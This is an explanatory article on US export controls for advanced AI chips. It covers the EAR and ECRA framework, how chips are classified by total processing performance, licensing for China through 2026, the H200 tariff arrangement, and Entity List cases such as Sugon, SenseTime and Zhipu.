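# US Export Administration Regulations and the Entity List as controls on AI chips

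## The law, the agency and how a chip comes under the regulations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the United States' rules on exporting dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). They are published in parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Most ordinary goods can be exported without a license, but advanced AI chips, the processors that companies use in large numbers to train and run AI models, often need one. BIS began its current series of restrictions on selling these chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules many times since, most recently in November 2026.

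Suppose a company wants to ship a few racks of AI servers to a customer abroad. In BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*, part 732 of the regulations, the route to a lawful shipment has 29 numbered steps. For the servers they boil down to seven questions:

1. Are the servers subject to the EAR at all?
2. What is their Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code for an entry on BIS's Commerce Control List? Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090.
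3. Which country are they going to?
4. Who will receive them?
5. What will the recipient use them for?
6. If the answers so far call for a license, does a license exception remove the need for one?
7. If not, by what standard will officials judge the application?

A yes to the first question means only that BIS has jurisdiction. Whether the shipment needs a license depends on ten "general prohibitions", the first three of which concern the product and its destination. The exporter looks up the reason for control attached to the ECCN (national security, say) and checks it against the country's row in a grid called the Country Chart, where an X means a license is required. For AI chips, BIS specifies the destinations in the text of the regulations instead.

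The other seven prohibitions include bans on certain users and uses, embargoes, and a ban on dealing in goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to. They generally apply to everything subject to the EAR, including the unlisted goods that BIS labels EAR99. An ordinary office server can therefore need a license if the buyer is on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties to whom exports need a license even when the same exports to others may not. BIS's *License Exceptions* defines a license exception as an authorization to ship without a license under stated conditions. These exceptions mostly apply to the product-and-destination prohibitions, not to these seven.

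The rules for a destination usually depend on its country groups, which BIS lists in a supplement to part 740. A country can be in several groups. Group D:1 holds countries of national security concern, D:4 those of missile-technology concern, D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China, and E:1 the state sponsors of terrorism. Membership follows foreign policy. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, after the State Department had dropped it from the arms embargo list, but kept it in D:1, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). For AI chips, BIS considers where the buyer is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. Companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau need a license wherever they operate. BIS had to issue guidance on this point, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced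 Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

### The 2018 act

For most of the two decades before 2018, no export control statute was in force to authorize the EAR. Congress had let the Export Administration Act of 1979 lapse, for the last time in August 2001. Presidents kept the regulations in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions, by declaring a national emergency and renewing it every year. ECRA became law on August 13, 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. It gave the EAR permanent statutory authority, as Crowell & Moring's *Plugging the Gaps on Transfers of U.S. Sensitive Emerging Technology* (2018) reported, and repealed nearly all of the 1979 act.

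Congress began ECRA with a statement of policy, now section 4811 in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). The government may use export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the US economy, and only to the extent necessary to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security, or to further foreign policy and meet international obligations. The listed purposes include preserving US military superiority and protecting human rights. But Congress also wrote that national security depends on American leadership in technology, which requires US companies to be competitive in global markets, and that unilateral controls are generally less effective when the same items are widely available from foreign sources. Both sides of the argument over selling chips to China can therefore quote the statute.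 The section closes by allowing the authority only in furtherance of "all of the objectives", which is hard to take literally because a control that deprives American chipmakers of their Chinese customers serves one objective but harms another to some degree.

The operative powers sit mainly in two sections. Section 1753 directs the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, whether the person making them is American or foreign. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country, so a server that never leaves its rack can still come to need a license. BIS leaned on that idea in November 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a data center abroad that already has its chips needs a license if it later starts supplying large amounts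 of computing to companies with headquarters in China. (That rule speaks of "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", following Executive Order 14434.)

Section 1754 gives the Commerce Secretary, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, the power to keep two lists: one of controlled items, and one of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security and foreign policy. The Secretary may require licenses, attach conditions to them, revoke them and create exceptions. The Secretary may also notify a single company that it needs a license. This is the quickest of these powers because BIS can restrict one firm's sales without publishing a rule.

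Section 1762 removes almost all of this from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make rules. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments and responds to them before it issues a rule, and a company that thinks the rule is arbitrary can sue under the act. BIS can skip those steps and is exempt from such suits. The President must still notify two congressional committees before amending the EAR, the Secretary must still report to Congress every year, and BIS can still impose a civil penalty only after offering a hearing on the record.

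Speed matters for chip rules because a long comment period would give buyers time to stockpile. BIS filed the November 2026 rule for public inspection on November 16 and it took effect on November 19, with comments open until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Companies therefore had no formal chance to comment on its reasoning before it bound them. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Treasury is not one of the three departments that section 1754 names, though the section allows for consulting others "as appropriate".

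One drawback of issuing rules without prior comment is that BIS sometimes has to take them back. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the scheme, but the text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations until November 2026, and Morrison Foerster describe a lack of clarity in the meantime about which parts still applied. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to firms that listed parties own by 50 percent or more, and suspended it within six weeks. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, and noted that BIS had not considered the comments already received. The missing comment period was not the only cause of these reversals. A change of administration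 did much to end the Diffusion Rule, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule because of trade talks with China. Still, earlier comments would have put the objections on record before companies had to comply.

### How US jurisdiction follows goods made abroad

In the simplest cases, BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, part 734, applies the EAR by location or origin. Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, even goods only passing through. So is every US-origin item anywhere in the world, however often it has changed hands. Most published software and technology is not covered. Goods made abroad can be subject to the EAR in two other ways.

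One way a foreign-made product becomes subject to the EAR is the de minimis rule, which applies when controlled US content exceeds a set share of the product's value. "Controlled" here means content that would itself need a license for the destination in question. The limit is 25 percent for most countries, including China, and 10 percent for the embargoed and terrorism-supporting countries in groups E:1 and E:2. For example, a foreign-built server worth \$400,000 that contains \$120,000 of controlled US parts is 30 percent controlled content, so it is subject to the EAR when shipped to China. With \$80,000 of such parts, the share is 20 percent, and the rule would cover the server if it were bound for Iran but not for China. For some items BIS has set the limit at zero, so any controlled US content makes them subject to the EAR. These include certain chipmaking machines and, since November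 2026, AI chips bound for data centers that the new remote-access control covers.

The other route, the foreign direct product rule, depends on how a product was made rather than what it contains. A foreign-made item can be subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. This makes the rule very broad, since one essential machine is enough. BIS narrows it by writing several versions, each with its own list of products and of destinations or end users. The national security version, for instance, covers only items under national security controls that are going to countries in groups D:1, E:1 or E:2, while others apply to particular companies on the Entity List.

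Suppose a company in London designs an AI chip and a foundry (a contract chipmaker) in Taiwan manufactures it. The chip has never been in the United States, is not of US origin and contains no controlled US parts, so the de minimis rule does not catch it. But the foundry cannot make the chip without etching and inspection machines derived from the kinds of US technology that the foreign direct product rule specifies. These machines are therefore major components of the plant, and the chip is their product. If the chip is also fast enough to fall under 3A090, it meets the terms of the rule's version for advanced computing items, in section 734.9(h). Morrison Foerster note that BIS kept that version's worldwide scope in November 2026, so the chip is subject to the EAR wherever the foundry sends it.

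Once a chip is subject to the regulations, whether its sale needs a license depends on the buyer. A sale to a Japanese company in Osaka needs no license based on destination. A sale to Shenzhen does, and so does a sale to the Osaka subsidiary of a company headquartered in Shenzhen. Malaysian buyers have needed a license since November 2026, when BIS extended the requirement to Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk of diversion. A British designer may therefore need a US license to sell a Taiwanese-made chip to China.

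Chips from a foundry that used no specified US technology, software or equipment would fall outside the rule, which gives Chinese chipmakers a further reason to replace American machines. The tests are also easy to get wrong. Miller & Chevalier describe two penalty cases from 2026. In one, Applied Materials misjudged whether equipment assembled in South Korea counted as foreign-made. In the other, Bosch overlooked the direct product rule at German plants.

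### Who decides on a license

BIS receives the application but does not decide alone. Congress required other agencies to participate "as appropriate" and endorsed the procedure in Executive Order 12981 of 1995, under which the Departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications. Each has 30 days from referral to give a recommendation. If they disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee for Export Policy, whose chair comes from Commerce and normally makes the decision after hearing the others. A department that objects can appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where officials of assistant-secretary rank decide by majority vote and Commerce can be outvoted. Further appeals can go to a board of cabinet secretaries and finally to the President. For a few subjects, including "emerging or foundational technology", ECRA allows the Operating Committee to decide by majority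 vote as well.

The order gives officials 90 days to resolve an application or send it to the President. Congress said in ECRA that it hoped they would generally finish within 30 days. Miller & Chevalier report that average processing slowed in 2025 and the first half of 2026. If a customer will not wait, a delay may have the same effect on the exporter as a refusal.

What officials do with an application depends on the license review policy that BIS has attached to the requirement:

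- **Presumption of approval:** they grant the license unless they find a reason not to.
- **Case-by-case review:** they start without a lean either way and weigh the particular item, user and use, along with any conditions in the rule.
- **Presumption of denial:** they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to make an exception.
- **Policy of denial:** they refuse, and an applicant has little to argue with.

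BIS can change this standard without changing the license requirement, and the effect on trade can be just as large. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The chips still needed a license, but exporters who met the criteria on security, testing and production had a realistic chance of getting one. It is hard for outsiders to judge how officials apply a standard, because ECRA keeps applications and decisions confidential unless the Secretary finds that releasing them serves the national interest. The congressional committees responsible can, however, demand to see them.

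Shipping without a required license exposes a company to civil penalties even if it did not mean to break the law. Under section 4819 of the U.S. Code, the maximum fine for each violation is \$300,000, adjusted somewhat upward for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The second figure applies once a transaction exceeds about \$150,000, and a single rack of AI servers sells for well over that. An unlicensed sale worth \$50 million could therefore bring a fine of \$100 million. BIS can also revoke licenses and bar the offender from exporting controlled items. Criminal penalties require a willful violation and can reach \$1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. A convicted offender must also forfeit the proceeds, and BIS may bar that person from exporting anything for up to ten years.

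## How AI chips are classified and licensed

BIS controls AI chips by their speed. To classify one, an exporter calculates one or two numbers from the manufacturer's specifications and compares them with the limits in ECCN 3A090. The main number is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs an AI model. Manufacturers count this as two operations, so the teraflops figure (trillions of floating-point operations per second) on a data sheet is usually 2 × MacTOPS. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different lengths comparable.

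Nvidia's H200, a data-center chip, is rated at about 989 teraflops for 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16). For 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the TPP stays almost the same. For 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations use, the speed is only about 67 teraflops and the TPP is 4,288. The exporter has to use the highest TPP. Nvidia also advertises 16-bit and 8-bit speeds twice as high, but BIS does not count them because they assume "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data.

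The second number is performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and BIS counts only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors. The H200's die measures about 814 square millimeters, so its performance density is about 19.4.

BIS set the present limits in October 2023, in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). None of the November 2026 changes that Morrison Foerster list alters them. A chip falls under an entry if it meets either of that entry's two lines:

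| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The H200 is at more than three times the first limit. The 2023 rule let exporters use a license exception to send .b data-center chips, but not .a ones, to China if they notified BIS first and it did not object.

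Neither entry covers chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so most gaming cards fall outside both. BIS controls any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, whatever its purpose. This included the RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time. Nvidia then released a slightly slower version for China.

A third entry, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. BIS added it in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The entry applies to memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second (GB/s) per square millimeter. Its main purpose is to keep this memory from Chinese companies that build their own AI processors. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes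 the aim of the 2024 rules as delaying China's development of advanced AI and a domestic chip industry.

Most buyers want servers rather than loose chips. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and components that contain at least one chip meeting the limits of 3A090.a or .b. Many servers also encrypt data, so they fall under older encryption entries such as 5A002 or 5A992, which carry lighter controls. To close this gap, BIS added a ".z" paragraph to these entries for products that also meet the 3A090 or 4A090 limits. A server classified as 5A992.z needs the same kind of license as the chips inside it.

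### The H20 and the problem of fixed limits

BIS's first chip rule, in October 2022, had a different second test, based on interconnect speed. A chip came under 3A090 only if it had a processing speed equivalent to at least 4,800 TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. BIS tested interconnect speed because companies train large models on thousands of chips at once, and slow links between them waste time. But a manufacturer could keep a chip outside 3A090 by reducing just one of the two speeds. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of about 4,990 and an interconnect speed of 600 GB/s. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but an interconnect speed of 400 GB/s. It later reduced the interconnect speed of the faster H100 too, and sold the result as the H800.

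In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect speed as a test under 3A090, as the National Law Review reported. TPP alone was now enough to control the A800 and H800. The performance density test addressed another workaround, in which a manufacturer sells small, efficient chips that each fall below the TPP limit and the buyer combines more of them.

Nvidia responded to these controls with the H20, which runs at about 148 teraflops for 16-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just over 1 percent below the 2,400 threshold in one line of 3A090.b. Nvidia used the same large die as in its faster chips but switched off much of the computing circuitry, so the performance density is only about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold in the other line. The same speed from a die of 400 square millimeters would have meant a density of 5.92 and put the H20 in 3A090.a.

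The H20 was also better than its TPP suggests. It has about 15 percent of the H200's processing speed, but its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 for the H100. When a language model answers a single user, the chip must read all of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) for each new word or piece of a word, so a model with 70 GB of weights can produce at most about 57 pieces a second on an H20 and about 48 on an H100. With many users at once, or in training, processing speed matters more and the H100 is far ahead. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure for training but a poor one for some uses of a trained model.

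In April 2025 BIS used its power to notify a single company and told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to export the H20 to China and the other D:5 countries. The requirement also covered any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia, which had built up stock for Chinese customers, took a charge of about \$4.5 billion. Such a letter binds only the company that receives it, and competitors may not know the new limit.

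### License policy for China up to 2026

From October 2022, officials reviewed applications to send 3A090 chips to China under a presumption of denial. The October 2023 rule extended the license requirement to more countries, and to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they bought the chips.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended the license requirement to almost every country, with exceptions for close allies. It limited most other countries to 790 million TPP each through 2027, or about 50,000 H200s. It also introduced an ECCN, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it in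 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster notes that 4E091 was also removed.

For the 18 months in between, it was unclear whether the headquarters requirement still applied to Chinese companies' data centers outside China. The requirement had taken effect on November 17, 2023, originally in section 744.23 of the regulations. The Diffusion Rule moved it, for the most powerful chips, into section 742.6 as part of the new worldwide requirement. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued May 31, 2026, BIS said that it had stopped enforcing only what the Diffusion Rule had added, and that the older requirement had therefore remained in force all along.

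NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* gives a different account, in which the Commerce Department itself created an opening with its May 2025 announcement. It is unclear how many chips were shipped through that opening in the following year. BIS seems to have the better legal argument, because it had promised only not to enforce the rule's new requirements, and this requirement already existed. In practice, though, there probably was a gap. An exporter who looked up section 742.6 would have found the old and new requirements merged into one, BIS took a year to explain which part survived, and the same guidance let bona fide data-center operators keep using the chips they had.

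### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into the regulations on January 15, 2026 by moving some chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. BIS plainly set these limits to fit existing products. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, which BIS also named, has about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer B200, with roughly 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s, exceeds both limits.

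The route and the location of the buyer matter as much as the chip. If Nvidia exports an H200 from the United States to Tencent in Shenzhen, the application gets case-by-case review. If the chip goes to Shenzhen straight from Taiwan, or from the United States to a Tencent data center in Malaysia, the presumption of denial still applies. The applicant must also meet a long list of conditions:

- **US supply.** The exports must not delay any order from a US customer for the applicant's advanced chips, or take foundry capacity away from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for US users.
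- **Volume.** Exports of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the applicant has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch.
- **Users.** The chips may not go to military or military-intelligence users or to parties on the Entity List, and these may not have remote access to them. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers. The applicant must list remote users in, or headquartered in, eight countries including China and Russia.
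- **Cloud services.** A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must check a sample from every shipment, on US soil, before it leaves.

BIS's introduction to the rule defines the 50 percent cap by product shipped, while the regulation defines it by aggregate TPP. For a single model, both measures give the same limit, so a company that had sold a million H200s in the United States could send 500,000 to China. The cap also discourages companies from making another chip like the H20, since a chip made only for China has no US sales and therefore no quota.

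The supply and volume conditions are fairly easy to check against a company's sales records, and the laboratory test checks the hardware itself. The conditions on users are much weaker, because Nvidia has to certify who will use the chips but gets this information from the Chinese buyer, who has a strong incentive to give answers that will get the license approved. BIS said it would "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications by any method it considered appropriate, but it did not describe how it would do so inside a Chinese data center.

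### The 25 percent payment

The US government also takes a share of these sales. It first tried this in August 2025, when it agreed to license the H20 and Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from China. This arrangement had legal problems because ECRA bars the government from charging a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application, and the Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports.

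For the H200, the government raised the share to 25 percent and turned it into an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says that they can be sent to China through the United States so that the tariff can be collected. Trump imposed the tariff by proclamation on January 14, 2026, under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for US data centers and several other domestic uses, so the tariff applies mostly to chips passing through the United States.

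BIS's rule does not mention the payment, but it requires the detour through the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review, and the laboratory must test the chips in the country's "customs territory." That wording appears to rule out foreign-trade zones, where companies can handle goods without paying duty.

On paper, the tariff is neither an export tax nor a license fee, since it is charged on imports and nobody pays it for a license. An opponent could reply that a tariff on chips imported only to be re-exported is in substance an export tax. The tariff is also hard to justify as protection against a threatening import, because any threat comes from where the chips go next. But the companies best placed to sue want the licenses, so they may be reluctant to challenge it.

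### Licenses, shipments and the case for selling

License records are normally confidential, but on November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his authority under ECRA to publish some. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The records cover December 2025 through May 2026, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If Nvidia and AMD had shipped all the approved chips, the 50 percent cap would have required US sales of nearly 1.8 million of the same models.

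Approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this called into question whether Commerce had done any serious security review. The Pentagon's list is separate from the Entity List, and BIS's January rule does not bar companies on the Pentagon's list from receiving licenses. Commerce replied that the rule imposes significant additional security requirements on applicants.

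Far fewer chips have reached Chinese data centers. Reuters reported in May that none had been delivered, and in July Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told the committee that there had been "very few". By then, Beijing was the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China was allowing in limited numbers of H200s for ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

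At the end of that month, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). It then sold \$2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the quarter to October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them but did not explain why.

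Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were in Hong Kong pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. These figures are hard to reconcile, because \$2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at \$25,000 to \$30,000 each. It is also unclear whether "shipped to China" includes the chips in Hong Kong, which the EAR treat as part of China but Beijing's import controls do not.

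Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that licensed sales preserve American influence over China's AI industry and that restrictions could give Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, a protected market. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) contrasts this with the view of Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, that the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. Both have a commercial interest, Huang in selling chips and Amodei in keeping them from competitors.

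The case against the sales is largely about quantity. An H200 has nearly seven times the processing speed of an H20, so 879,000 H200s would match almost 6 million H20s. That would help Chinese developers a great deal if computing power is what holds them back, and the same chips can serve military purposes. Huang's case for the sales depends on Chinese companies staying with Nvidia long enough to slow Huawei down. Beijing restricted imports to reduce dependence on US technology, so it seems to agree with him that they slow domestic chipmakers. It is therefore unlikely to let Chinese companies buy enough H200s for his strategy to work. So far, its import controls have probably kept more H200s out of Chinese data centers than BIS's conditions have.

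## How the Entity List works and which Chinese AI firms are on it

Under the January 2026 rule, Tencent and Alibaba can receive H200s, but Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, cannot, because BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

### Getting on the list, and off it

To list a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. This standard, in BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities*, does not require the company to have broken any law. The section's examples include supporting terrorism, obstructing US officials checking on exported goods, and conduct that merely creates a risk of violating the EAR. A company can also be listed through no fault of its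 own if its government keeps refusing to let those officials in.

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies are on the list. Its members come from Commerce (the chair), State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. Any of these departments can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry. A department that loses a vote can appeal to the same higher bodies that hear appeals over license decisions. The procedure gives the company no hearing before the vote.

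BIS then publishes the addition in the Federal Register as a final rule, which usually takes effect at once. Goods already on their way to the company may still be delivered within a set time. The rule gives a short reason for the listing, and the entry itself has the company's name, aliases and addresses, along with the terms of the restriction:

- **License requirement:** usually "all items subject to the EAR", down to an ordinary laptop. It applies whenever the listed company is the purchaser, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user.
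- **License exceptions:** almost always none.
- **Review policy:** usually a presumption of denial.

A company can ask the committee in writing to remove it from the list, but it cannot appeal the decision within BIS. One department can block a removal at this level, although the others can take the case higher. KPMG's *U.S. BIS removes entity, aliases from Entity List* (2025) describes how BIS removed a Chinese entity in November 2025 after commitments to improve export compliance. BIS can also remove entities for diplomatic reasons, as in January 2025, when it took three Indian nuclear organizations off the list, mainly to advance energy cooperation with India.

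Being on the Entity List is much less restrictive than being under the Treasury Department's best-known sanctions, which freeze a target's assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. Under the EAR, Americans may still buy a listed company's products, subscribe to its AI models and invest in it, unless another law forbids doing so. Foreign companies may sell a listed company anything not subject to the EAR. The listed company can also download most open-source American software, which is outside the EAR.

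A listing added little to the controls on the fastest AI chips until January 2026, because every company in China already needed a license for them. It mattered more for goods that other Chinese companies could buy without a license, such as slower chips, ordinary servers and spare parts.

### Footnotes 1 and 4

An ordinary listing also leaves a gap for companies that design chips. The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing covers chips fast enough to fall under 3A090, so a listed Chinese designer could still have a slower chip made in Taiwan. BIS closes this gap for selected companies by adding a numbered footnote to their entries.

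Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, footnotes 1 and 4 keep the usual test of whether an item was made with specified US technology, software or equipment, but set no minimum speed. They apply only if the seller also knows that the footnoted company is a party to the deal, or that the item will go into something the company makes, buys or orders. Almost every advanced foundry's output meets the technology test, so a footnoted company's foundry needs a US license to supply it with even the simplest chip.

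BIS created the footnote 1 rule in 2020 for Huawei and its affiliates, and TSMC stopped making chips for them. It introduced footnote 4 in October 2022, mainly for organizations connected with supercomputing. The two rules are nearly the same, but footnote 4 covers products of a slightly longer list of US technologies. Footnote 1 is also more permissive, because it allows license exceptions for foreign-made items and case-by-case review of items for older phone networks. According to Timewell (2026), both rules were still in force in October 2026, with no exemption for shipments from Japan.

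Sophgo's case shows why BIS applies footnotes to chip designers as well as final customers. Malay Mail (2025) reported that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Beijing designer, turned up in a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC would have needed a license to make that chip for Huawei, but the footnote 1 rule applies only if the manufacturer has "knowledge" of where the chip is going. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, but even that is hard to prove when an unlisted company places the order. BIS listed Sophgo and 15 related entities with footnote 4 in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). Because Sophgo is a party to any order it places, TSMC now needs a license to make any of Sophgo's chips, whether or not Huawei is involved.

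### Sugon, SenseTime and Zhipu

BIS has listed Chinese AI and computing companies for quite different reasons, and the evidence it has published varies a lot in detail.

**Sugon** makes supercomputers and servers in Beijing. BIS listed it on June 24, 2019, together with three affiliates and an institute owned by the Chinese military. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (BIS, 2019) describes Sugon as one of three organizations leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion calculations per second. BIS also noted that Sugon itself had publicly acknowledged having military customers.

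All five entities now needed a license to receive US goods, and applications faced a presumption of denial. *U.S. Targets China's Supercomputing Push With New Export Restrictions* (O'Keeffe, 2019) described them as effectively cut off from US technology. The affiliates, known as Hygon, had been designing server processors with technology licensed from the American chipmaker AMD. They received no newer designs from AMD but kept developing the one they had. Hygon's annual revenue grew from about 0.4 billion yuan in 2019 to 9.2 billion (about \$1.3 billion) in 2024, and Sugon's from 9.1 billion in 2018 to 13.1 billion in 2024. The listing may still have done harm. Chinese state buyers were replacing foreign processors during those years, so Hygon would have gained customers anyway, and with AMD's newer designs it would have had a better product to sell them.

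**SenseTime** was best known for facial recognition when BIS listed it on October 9, 2019. BIS's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers 20 police bodies in Xinjiang and eight companies, including SenseTime, its competitors Megvii and Yitu, the speech-recognition company iFlytek and the camera maker Hikvision. BIS stated that the entities were implicated in human rights abuses in China's campaign of mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uighurs and other Muslim minorities. It based the listings on foreign policy interests rather than national security and did not describe what each company had done. The terms were almost the same as Sugon's, except that BIS would review license applications for a few items, such as protective equipment, case by case.

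SenseTime replied that it was deeply disappointed. WorldECR (2019) reported that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was reviewing a joint project with the company, although a listing does not forbid research partnerships as such. SenseTime sold shares in Hong Kong in December 2021. By then the Treasury had put it on a separate list that bars Americans from buying its securities, which the Entity List does not do. SenseTime's revenue rose from 3.0 billion yuan in 2019 to 4.7 billion in 2021, then fell to 3.8 billion in 2024. Lower spending by Chinese cities on surveillance systems probably contributed more to the fall than the Entity List did, and SenseTime has since moved much of its business to generative AI.

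**Zhipu** was the first of the three whose main business was large language models. BIS added it and nine related companies on January 16, 2025. Its stated reason, a single sentence in the Federal Register (2025), is that the companies advance China's military modernization through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". BIS did not name a military customer, contract or project. It may well have classified evidence of one, but outsiders cannot check this, and the same reason could apply to many Chinese AI companies.

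Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis and would not significantly affect its business, because it had all the core technology it needed, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. The listing did not stop it from raising money or releasing models. The company published the weights of its GLM-4.5 model in July 2025 and raised about \$560 million in a Hong Kong share sale in January 2026. That month it also released an image model trained on Huawei chips. Its 2024 revenue was small, at 312 million yuan (about \$43 million).

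Zhipu's prediction was plausible at the time. The company already needed a license for the best Nvidia chips, and BIS did not give it a footnote 4 designation, so foreign companies could still sell it slower chips that were outside the EAR. The listing became a bigger handicap a year later, when Zhipu's unlisted competitors became eligible for H200s.

### Other AI listings and their effects

BIS has listed many other Chinese organizations that build AI systems or the hardware for them. These are the main additions from 2021 to 2025:

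| Date | Organizations | BIS's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Phytium and six other supercomputing organizations | Supercomputers for the military |
| December 2022 | Cambricon and other AI chip companies | Close ties to government bodies that support the military |
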